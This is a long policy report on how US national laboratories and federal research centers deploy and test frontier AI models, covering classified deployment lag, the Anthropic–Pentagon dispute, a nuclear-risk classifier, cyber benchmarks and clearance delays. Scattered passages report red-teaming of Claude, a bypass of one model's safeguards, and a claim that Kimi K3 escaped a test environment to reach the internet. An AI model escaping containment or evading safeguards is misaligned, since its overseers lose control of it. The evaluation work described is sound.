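Unclassified government services offer a rough comparison, though they vary widely. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that on June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request. By August 4, agencies could use GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that had passed FedRAMP, the government's security review for unclassified cloud services. The lag was therefore at most 39 days. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that the government release came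 just weeks after one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack.

The Pentagon's own version of ChatGPT took much longer. On February 9, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom model for the military's AI platform, which has three million users. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the military's ChatGPT went live on August 31 after months of security testing. If these are the same service, it took 203 days from announcement to launch, nearly as long as Venado took, even though it handles no classified information.

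The difference is probably that GPT-5.6 went into an already approved service, while the Pentagon was setting up a new one. If so, a second model on Venado should arrive faster than o3 did.

Public release is also becoming a less reliable starting point for measuring lag. In 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. A laboratory that took part could begin its security work early and have a model running on a classified network soon after its public release, or before. The framework for these examinations was still incomplete in July, and NNSA has not announced any arrangement for its laboratories to take part.

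### What a lag of several months costs

A delay of 134 days matters more when models improve quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol had a limited release in June 2026. On o3's schedule, it would have reached a classified network on November 7, after OpenAI had introduced GPT-6.

The gap also depends on the kind of work. An old model can still summarize a report or explain a piece of Fortran, the programming language of many physics codes. The gap is wider for software agents, which write code, run it and correct their own mistakes. Many government programmers were using such agents outside the classified networks by early 2026. To run one on an isolated machine, a laboratory needs newer model weights, the agent's software and a safe place for the agent to run programs.

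Suppose the latest model raises an open researcher's output by a fraction *a*, and the older model on the classified network raises a cleared researcher's output by a smaller fraction *b*. If they are otherwise equal, the cleared researcher works at this fraction of the open rate:

(1 + *b*) / (1 + *a*)

When AI helped only modestly, *a* might have been 10% and *b* 5%, which gives 0.95. If the latest models add 60% and the older ones 30%, the result is 0.81. The old model provides half the benefit of the new one in both cases, yet the loss grows from about 5% to 19%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the productivity loss from secrecy in AI, *L*, could grow even if the deployment lag stays the same. *L* is therefore not fixed, and estimates made before AI assistants existed leave this part out.

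A hybrid institution can recover some of the loss by having scientists use the newest model on an unclassified network to write general-purpose programs, then move them to the classified network. If half of the work could be done this way, the 19% loss would fall to about 10%. This approach is limited because prompts to a commercial service disclose information to the company, and a series of individually harmless questions can together reveal a secret, as harmless facts in a paper can.

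### Other routes into the laboratories

NNSA's newest route is a cloud it set up with Amazon Web Services and announced on June 30, 2026. NNSA says this is the first cloud with enterprise authorization for Secret/Restricted Data, which means one approval covers the whole nuclear weapons organization. The laboratories that design weapons and the plants that make them can use the same tools there, instead of each site running its own.

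A shared cloud could reduce the deployment lag, because staff would install and approve a model once for all sites. It would also make offering models from several companies easier. Frontier models could run on the cloud, but NNSA's announcement doesn't name any AI model, so it doesn't show that they do yet.

Other classified clouds already existed, including versions of Microsoft's Azure for Secret and Top Secret information, which the company promotes to the national laboratories. Approval for ordinary Secret information does not automatically cover Restricted Data, so a model available to an intelligence agency may still be unavailable to a weapons designer.

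Most laboratory employees who use commercial models do so on unclassified networks. Sandia has run an internal chatbot, SandiaAI Chat, since May 2024 and later let users upload their own data for analysis. It is probably the private service that Microsoft says runs on Azure with OpenAI's models. If so, Sandia's staff had a tool for sensitive unclassified work more than a year before o3 was running on Venado's classified network.

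Livermore opened Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise to its whole staff in July 2025, FedScoop reported, after a pilot and a March event that introduced thousands of its scientists to the technology. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* puts the number of people with access at about 10,000 and lists nuclear deterrence among the research areas Claude would support. The plan included a later service at FedRAMP High, the strictest level for unclassified data. Scientists could therefore use Claude for unclassified parts of deterrence work, such as reading published papers, but not for weapon designs.

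By August 2025, Anthropic had worked with NNSA for more than a year on ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The two also built a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. There was no later public announcement that Claude was running on a laboratory's classified network.

In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI signed broader agreements with the Energy Department as part of the Genesis Mission. Anthropic's agreement covers all 17 national laboratories. OpenAI's is a memorandum of understanding, which sets up a way to share information and leaves projects to later contracts.

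The laboratories can also train their own models. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a prototype using federated learning, in which each laboratory trains the same model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the weights, so they can learn from one another's data without exchanging it. The method suits specialized problems, but it can't replace a frontier model because no laboratory has the computing power or the general training data to make one.

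| Route | Information it may handle | Commercial model named publicly | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Classified, including weapons research | OpenAI's o3 | August 2025 |
| NNSA cloud with Amazon | Secret/Restricted Data | None | June 2026 |
| SandiaAI Chat | Sensitive but unclassified | OpenAI models, if it is the Azure service | May 2024 |
| Claude at Livermore | Unclassified | Claude | July 2025, for all staff |

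### The break with Anthropic

In early 2026 a dispute over military uses of Claude threatened the laboratories' access to it. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. The company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

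Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone and that nobody had settled who would be accountable for them. AI could also allow surveillance on a new scale, for example by analyzing personal data that the government buys. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that existing law already restricted these uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing." *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Pentagon offered to acknowledge the restrictions in writing, but that Anthropic thought the text had loopholes.

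*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post account that negotiators argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States. The Pentagon was concerned that a supplier's rules could get in the way at a critical moment. Anthropic held that a general permission would also cover uses it considered dangerous.

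On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies on social media to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Justice Department later made an argument similar to Trump's, telling a court that the terms had become unacceptable "for national security reasons", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026).

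Soon afterward, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The two companies' stated principles were thus similar, and they differed more over how far to trust the government's interpretation of them.

The order was unclear about timing. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that most agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology at once and that the Pentagon had six months. But NASA, a civilian agency, said it would meet a six-month deadline. Nearly three weeks later, many agencies had no formal instructions beyond the president's post, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026).

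Hegseth declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Hybrid institutions such as MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and the operators of the weapons laboratories work for the Pentagon, so a literal reading might have required them to drop Claude even for unrelated open research. Anthropic argued that the declaration could apply only to work on Pentagon contracts.

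### Did the laboratories stop using Claude?

When the order came, Claude was available across Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. Other laboratories may also have been using it without appearing in agencies' public lists of AI projects, which omit most research and all national security uses.

In early March an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", and the department gave The Hill the same answer on March 17. It did not announce a shutdown, and it did not reply when FedScoop asked about its plans to phase out Claude for the article *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

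Other agencies acted faster. The Department of Health and Human Services gave thousands of employees a few hours to save their work, and some employees lost chats and code. About 100 programmers at the Treasury switched to OpenAI's and Google's tools without much trouble. The State Department had built its chatbot to use several companies' models, which made it easier to remove one.

In late March a federal district court ruled that the government's measures against Anthropic were unlawful and temporarily blocked them, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. On August 27, exactly six months after the president's order, a judge sided with Anthropic again. The following week Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company was "back on the right side" with the administration, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump's Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026).

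Even after the ruling and Lutnick's remark, it remains unclear whether Livermore or Berkeley ever switched Claude off and, if so, when they restored access. A laboratory that waited for the department's review may never have had to switch it off, because the first court decision came within about a month, but one that followed the president's post literally would have lost access immediately.

A second interruption in June, unrelated to the military dispute, showed that laboratories can suddenly lose access to commercial models even for unclassified work. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, AP reported. The company made Fable 5 widely available on June 30 but restored Mythos 5 only to US organizations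 that the government had approved.

Venado was less exposed to this kind of interruption. OpenAI can't remotely withdraw weights stored on an isolated computer, so o3 would keep running through a dispute or an outage. But if the government ordered a model removed, replacing it would be harder there than in an office with an internet connection. Los Alamos needed 210 days to go from an agreement to a working model, and the six-month phase-out lasted 181 days. If Claude had been the only model on Venado, the laboratory would have had to work faster than it did in 2025 to replace it before the deadline.

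## What do these institutions add to the testing of frontier AI models?

A tester has to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether an AI model's instructions for building one would work. Most Americans who know this hold Q clearances and work for the Energy Department or its laboratories, and the law forbids them to tell an AI company what they know. The company's own staff can ask the model the same questions, but they can't judge whether the answers are correct. They might worry about a confident description that is full of errors and overlook a dull sentence that contains a real secret.

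Marking a model's answers discloses information. If a cleared physicist tells a company which three of ten answers are correct, the company learns three secrets. For the same reason, the Energy Department tells cleared staff not to confirm or deny weapons information that appears in public. The experts' questions also reveal which parts of the problem they think are hard.

AI companies also have things they can't share, such as their users' private conversations. NNSA and its laboratories have long written versions of classified knowledge that people without clearances are allowed to receive, and one AI company needed that skill.

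### The nuclear classifier

NNSA and Anthropic began working together in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to make it produce harmful output about nuclear weapons. NNSA then wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's team see it, though that does not make the list public.

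Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts e-mail. The two sides then had to test it without exchanging secrets or users' messages. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA, generated more like them, and ran them all through the classifier. It used more than 300 of these synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA's experts checked whether the classifier had labeled each prompt correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

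Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Those three figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts. If a fraction *p* of them was harmful, then

0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

so *p* is 0.038 divided by 0.052, or about 73%. For a test of exactly 300 prompts, the counts would be roughly these:

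| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The detection rate is based on a couple of hundred prompts, so it is a fairly solid estimate for prompts of this kind. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of benign prompts would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in 26. By the usual 95% standard, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 4%.

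That range makes a large difference in real use, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. Over 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, a false-positive rate of 4% would produce 4,000 false alarms, while a rate of 0.1% would produce 100. A test in which nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful is a poor guide to which rate would apply.

Anthropic has run the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for real traffic, which would be the most useful number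 for other companies considering the tool. It offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that such tools address the right danger. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), which came out before the classifier, Khlaaf and coauthors argued that the risk of general-purpose models helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is largely hypothetical. They also argued that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. If so, a model that was not trained on weapons secrets cannot produce them, and a filter for such secrets protects very little.

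The argument that models can't work out things missing from their training data looks weaker than it did in 2024, because by 2026 they were finding large numbers of software flaws that nobody had recorded. Nuclear weapons may be different, since much of what designers know came from explosive tests that outsiders can't repeat. Only evaluators with security clearances can establish how far a model gets using published physics alone, and they would probably have to classify the answer.

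Khlaaf's other objection is about priorities. *Mind the Gap* warns that the focus on weapons of mass destruction draws attention away from the use of the same commercial models for military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) objects that nobody has agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, and that the question calls for democratic deliberation. Neither point shows that the nuclear classifier doesn't work, but NNSA and one company decided between themselves what counts as a worrying conversation, and outsiders cannot review the list.

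### Biology at the laboratory bench

Far less of biology than of weapons physics is secret by law, so Los Alamos could plan its tests with OpenAI more openly. The two announced the work in July 2024. Experts and novices would carry out safe, standard laboratory tasks and solve the problems that came up, with help from GPT-4o. This model, then OpenAI's newest, could take in images and speech as well as text.

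Written exams miss much of what matters in a laboratory. A novice may follow a protocol word for word and still ruin the experiment through clumsy technique. A model that can look at a photograph of the result might spot the mistake, but one that scores very well on a written exam may be little help to someone with poor technique. The harmless tasks stood in for dangerous ones that need similar skills, much as Livermore's proxy applications stand in for its weapons codes. The design therefore reveals nothing sensitive, but experts must judge whether the results carry over to the dangerous tasks.

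The findings are hard to assess. In December 2025, OpenAI said the project was meant to provide more realistic measurement, with expert oversight and careful study design, but it gave no results. GPT-4o is several generations old, so any numbers from 2024 would now be mostly of historical interest. Los Alamos's public contribution is a method that it could use again on newer models.

Evaluators want to measure "uplift", the difference between what people achieve with a model and without it. A hands-on study can measure this directly by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary resources. Such studies are slow and need laboratory space, trained supervisors and safety approvals, all of which Los Alamos already has.

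Written tests are cheaper, and companies can build them without a national laboratory. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both beneficial and harmful uses. It developed the test with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). About 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered questions even when they recognized a possible harmful use. The researchers did not find that refusals became more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, a pattern they had expected.

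DualChem needed chemists with doctorates but did not need Restricted Data. It can state which answers are right and explain why, which NNSA could not do for nuclear questions. A national laboratory's secret knowledge is therefore most valuable in nuclear testing, while its facilities may matter more in chemistry and biology. CAISI is also working on common methods, and NIST, the standards agency that houses it, is taking comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until February 22, 2027.

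### MITRE's tests of hacking skill

MITRE began a project called OCCULT in the spring of 2024 to measure how well language models and AI agents perform in offensive cyber operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. The team distinguished models by their autonomy. A model may only answer a person's questions, work alongside a tool such as Caldera (which MITRE built to imitate intruders), or run an operation alone.

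In early 2025 MITRE published three trial benchmarks, including a multiple-choice exam with 30 questions on 44 techniques from ATT&CK, its public catalog of intruders' behavior. Names and network addresses changed between runs so that a model could not rely on memorized answers. Cyber Security News reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, got every question right, while the older Mixtral 8x22B got 60%. A model with a true error rate of almost 10% could still get a perfect score on 30 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored a little over 90% on a longer version of the exam.

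The exam measured knowledge, but a model that recognizes the right technique may still fail partway through a real operation. MITRE's other two benchmarks moved toward practice by having models analyze a network and act in a simulated one. OCCULT's main value was probably this framework, because the scores dated quickly. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security testing company Irregular, describes existing cyber benchmarks as gradually becoming saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high for a test to distinguish them. If a laboratory takes a year to design and clear a cyber test, the test may be too easy by the time it is ready.

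RAND, which runs four FFRDCs, has studied how AI agents help people without technical training carry out cyberattacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing agents against active defenders, meaning people or programs that respond during the attack. Most tests use a passive target, and a competent security team might still notice an agent that succeeds against one. MITRE is well placed to run the harder tests with active defenders because its ATT&CK framework came out of games between attackers and defenders on its own network.

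In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In an August 13 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, quoted their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna added that the model had since escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

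That finding alone does not show how dangerous the model's attacks would be, because an attempted attack may fail. The escape is more relevant to what a hybrid institution can offer a tester, because such an institution already has isolated computers and staff who are used to working on them.

### A classified benchmark

Much of the US government's own cyber testing of AI models became classified in 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model is above the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model".

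Developers can choose whether to take part. Those that do may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so a company can decline and still release its model.

The order does not mention the Energy Department, the national laboratories or FFRDCs. The three lead agencies must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", so a laboratory could help but is not assigned to. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had told the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office. The new benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not substitute for the nuclear tests,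 where the laboratories are hardest to replace.

A separate presidential memorandum, issued three days after the order, directs the Energy Secretary to work with the defense secretary, intelligence officials and industry to make data centers and advanced AI more secure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This could include joint testing and research. The task falls to the Energy Department, which would have to decide which laboratories to involve and how to pay them.

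Testers have good reasons to keep parts of such a benchmark secret. Once the questions circulate, developers may train on them, accidentally or deliberately, which makes the scores much less informative. A detailed cyber test could also reveal the NSA's capabilities to adversaries. But a tester can keep the questions secret and still describe the method and publish the scores, as Scale AI did with DualChem.

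Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the agencies can do the work. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, describes CISA as "in tatters" after the administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Congressional Research Service says the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear who should do technical work such as building the benchmark. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about frontier models would attract thieves.

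The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

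### The limits on CAISI

CAISI had been the government's main public tester of AI models. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, set up a task force on national security testing in November 2024 that included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. The task force connected the laboratories to a civilian agency that could publish.

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. Unnamed sources told the Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those officials. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's account, adds that CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group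 to do what CAISI already did.

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it later removed the details from its website without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reports that several federal officials had questioned whether the government should have early access to frontier models, because foreign spies might target it.

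In a letter of June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the pause on publication. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help companies and other evaluators. In the August letter, Khanna also demanded an explanation. He noted that CAISI had lost two directors since April, one after four days, and had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

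After June, NIST listed CAISI assessments of three Chinese models, two versions of Z.ai's GLM and Kimi K3, but none of an American model. Under its new name, the center is to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the Energy Department and others, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The mandate still allows the laboratories to contribute through CAISI, but the public may not learn what they find about the American models that most Americans use.

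After June, the American public learned more from CAISI about the hacking skills of a Chinese model than about those of the newest American models. Companies can use published results to decide how urgently to improve their defenses, and other researchers can criticize the tests. Spies and criminals can also use the results to learn which models are worth stealing or misusing, but they could learn much the same from the developers' advertising.

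### Could FFRDCs act as outside assessors?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed giving FFRDCs a formal role in the classified process. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, one of its policy fellows, sets out the plan in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026). Liu's main complaint is that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The NSA could delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Developers may also decide not to take part, because they can't see the benchmark or check that the NSA applies it evenly.

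Under the proposal, the agencies would still write the benchmark, but the Pentagon would assign each test to an FFRDC. The candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The developer would give the chosen center access to its model. The center's staff would run the tests on isolated computers and keep full records. For each standard, they would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it falls short, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would make the final decision after receiving the report.

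The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which reprints the proposal, estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterward. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Pentagon's FFRDCs. But defense officials have had to put off FFRDC work because of that cap, so the centers would probably have to drop other work to make room.

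The 15 to 30 evaluations a year would themselves take 20 to 30 of those staff-years. If each evaluation took the full 30 days and they were spread evenly, one to three would be under way at any time, with about 12 to 16 people on each. That seems workable for a cyber test, but AI companies often release models within days of one another, and a team sized for the average month would struggle when several arrived together.

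The case for the plan depends on the assessors' independence, and the centers would at least be more independent of the developers than some of the Pentagon's current advisers. According to The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal*, the department has contracts under which AI companies forecast the risks of their own future products. Khlaaf called the reasoning behind this dubious. An FFRDC gets its money from its sponsor, so a developer can't pressure it by threatening to take its business elsewhere.

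Other ties to the companies are less obvious. Los Alamos has run OpenAI's o3 for its weapons scientists, and Livermore opened Claude to its entire staff. Neither lab is among the four proposed assessors, but either would be a natural choice if the process expanded to nuclear or biological risks. Their scientists might hesitate to recommend limits on a tool they use every day, or might welcome the job because it brings early access to the next version. MITRE needs the companies' cooperation for its ATLAS catalog. These ties don't disqualify anyone, and assessors need experience with frontier models to do the job well. But the centers would need to disclose the ties and keep people who manage the partnerships away from the tests.

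The bigger difficulty is the centers' dependence on the government. Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the outcome because developers don't pay them, but the agencies whose decisions they would check do pay them. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centers. The Institute for Defense Analyses' center does mathematics and computing for the NSA, so it would be reviewing its main customer's judgment. A sponsor can also reduce an FFRDC's work or decline to renew its agreement. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, a Pentagon-funded center would have found it awkward to give Claude a favorable report, even if its tests supported one.

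The proposal concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be better than the NSA checking its own work. That is reasonable, because people who did not help write a benchmark are more likely to notice a badly worded question or a program that scores answers wrongly, and they have little reason to hide such errors from the NSA. They would be less useful if the NSA's leaders wanted a particular result.

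Liu models the arrangement on FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine cloud services and officials make the final decision. FedRAMP's security requirements are public, however, so a cloud company that thinks an assessor has misread one can cite the text. An AI company would have to dispute an assessment without being allowed to see the standard.

FFRDC staff have shown that they can criticize work their own sponsor paid for. John McHugh was at the Software Engineering Institute when he published his critique of Lincoln Laboratory's intrusion data, and the Pentagon funded both institutions. But McHugh could publish his critique because the data were public. Under the federation's plan, the assessors' reports would be classified and sent to the sponsor. An unclassified summary of each test's method and result, like the assessments of Chinese models that CAISI still publishes, would make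 it harder for an agency to hide an unwelcome finding.

Using an FFRDC with a different sponsor would also provide some distance from the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new center under the Commerce Department. The ban on new Pentagon FFRDCs would not prevent this, and the center's staff would not depend on the Defense Department for their jobs. They would still answer to the Commerce Department, and the White House could tell them to stop publishing, as it reportedly told CAISI to do in June.

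## Which costs of secrecy do these institutions still pay?

Cleared scientists can learn new methods from an open research program, but the program can't speed up a background check or make a foreign colleague eligible for one. Hybrid institutions still face these delays and exclusions in full. The wait for a clearance is easy to measure, but there is no record of the discoveries a laboratory missed because the right person was not a US citizen. Low pay and safety shutdowns also hold the laboratories back, but secrecy causes only part of those losses.

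### Waiting for a clearance

The Energy Department reports clearance times for its contractors, who include the staff of 16 of the 17 national laboratories. In 2025, a new Top Secret clearance, roughly equivalent to the department's Q clearance, took an average of 187 days in one month and 153 in another, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

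Staff at MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute generally get their clearances through the Pentagon's system, which is slower. Around September 2026, employees of defense contractors waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers. The background investigation took 97 of those days, and the decision that followed took 126.

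The table also includes older Energy Department figures from ClearanceJobs (2018) and from a ClearanceJobs article on fiscal year 2024. The government-wide averages come from *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, a progress report by the Performance Accountability Council, the body in charge of vetting reform.

| Applicants | Period | Top Secret or Q | Secret or L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Early 2018 | 385 days | 177 days |
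| Energy Department | Fiscal 2024 | 144–174 days | 82–98 days |
| Energy Department contractors | 2025 | About 153–187 days | About 93–110 days |
| Whole government | Late 2025 | 205 days | 92 days |
| Defense contractors | About September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days |

The last row averages all cases, while the two rows above it leave out the slowest tenth. Researchers who have relatives abroad or have lived in several countries probably make up a large share of that tenth, and the AI field has many such researchers.

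Older averages are also unreliable. The Government Accountability Office checked timeliness data from seven agencies, including the Energy Department, for one quarter of fiscal 2024. Its report, *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), found that 86% of the figures were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Much of the data agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the waits. Officials said they had corrected the method from fiscal 2025. The improvement since 2018 is probably real, because even increasing the 2025 figures by a quarter would leave them far below 385 days.

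The average investigation for high-risk jobs, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, fell from 157 days to 60, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*. This improvement may not last, because the backlog of investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer. The council estimates that about 80% of workers can start before a final decision. At a weapons laboratory, this usually means starting on open research.

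The wait for a clearance matters more when people stay for less time. A delay of 170 days is less than 5% of a ten-year career at a laboratory, but about 16% of a three-year stay. AI researchers change jobs often, so the second figure may be closer for them. An official told the advisory committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably, so nearly all of this waiting falls on people whom the government eventually approves.

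A second wait can follow for access to individual compartments. Contractors complained at the same meeting that the military was slow to grant access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. A trial program in the Air Force cut processing times by 60% to 80%, and a Pentagon official said the program recovered about $100 million a year in work that companies could not otherwise bill. That is one of the few dollar figures for any cost of compartmentalization, though it covers only one step in one military department.

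### Researchers who can't get one

Of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute. Many of the 63% who earned their first degree abroad have since become American citizens, so the share who are not citizens is smaller, but it is still large. If it were half, citizenship rules would exclude the best candidate for a classified job about half the time. The second-best candidate may be nearly as good, but that is less likely for the most difficult problems.

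The laboratories' open work also depends on foreign scientists. More than half of the science and engineering postdocs at American universities hold temporary visas, and the national laboratories recruit from much the same pool. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (IANS, 2026) reports that Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to the national laboratories in fiscal 2025. Some visits may have lasted only a day, so the figure doesn't show how many researchers the laboratories would lose if the visits stopped.

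Since April 15, 2025, the NNSA laboratories have had to turn some of these people away even from unclassified work. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* bars the laboratories from admitting citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to nonpublic areas that directly support NNSA's mission. The Energy Secretary can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days ahead that the visit serves national security and will reveal no classified information, a process few scientists would go through for a seminar.

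The ban does not cover lawful permanent residents, international nuclear inspectors, or parts of a laboratory that NNSA neither funds nor uses. A Chinese postdoc on a work visa can't enter an NNSA-supported office at Livermore, but a Chinese colleague with a green card can, though neither can get a Q clearance. Visitors from a longer list of "sensitive" countries may enter after a background review, which Congress thinks should take no more than 15 days. The statute limits physical entry, so it does not by itself stop anyone at a university from writing a paper with a Livermore scientist.

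A U.S. House bill, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act), would go further by limiting admission at all the national laboratories, including those that do mostly open science. In June 2026, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, who had introduced such legislation, told the Energy Secretary that Chinese visits were a "systemic exposure" of the laboratories to an adversary.

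In its August 2026 science strategy, the White House promised to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in national security fields, although its security strategy a year earlier had said that such talent undercut American workers, as Graham (2026) noted in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that AI companies could protect their secrets by vetting people according to risk and still recruit from around the world. That approach could help a laboratory's open side, but the citizenship rule for clearances would still apply on the classified side.

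### Pay

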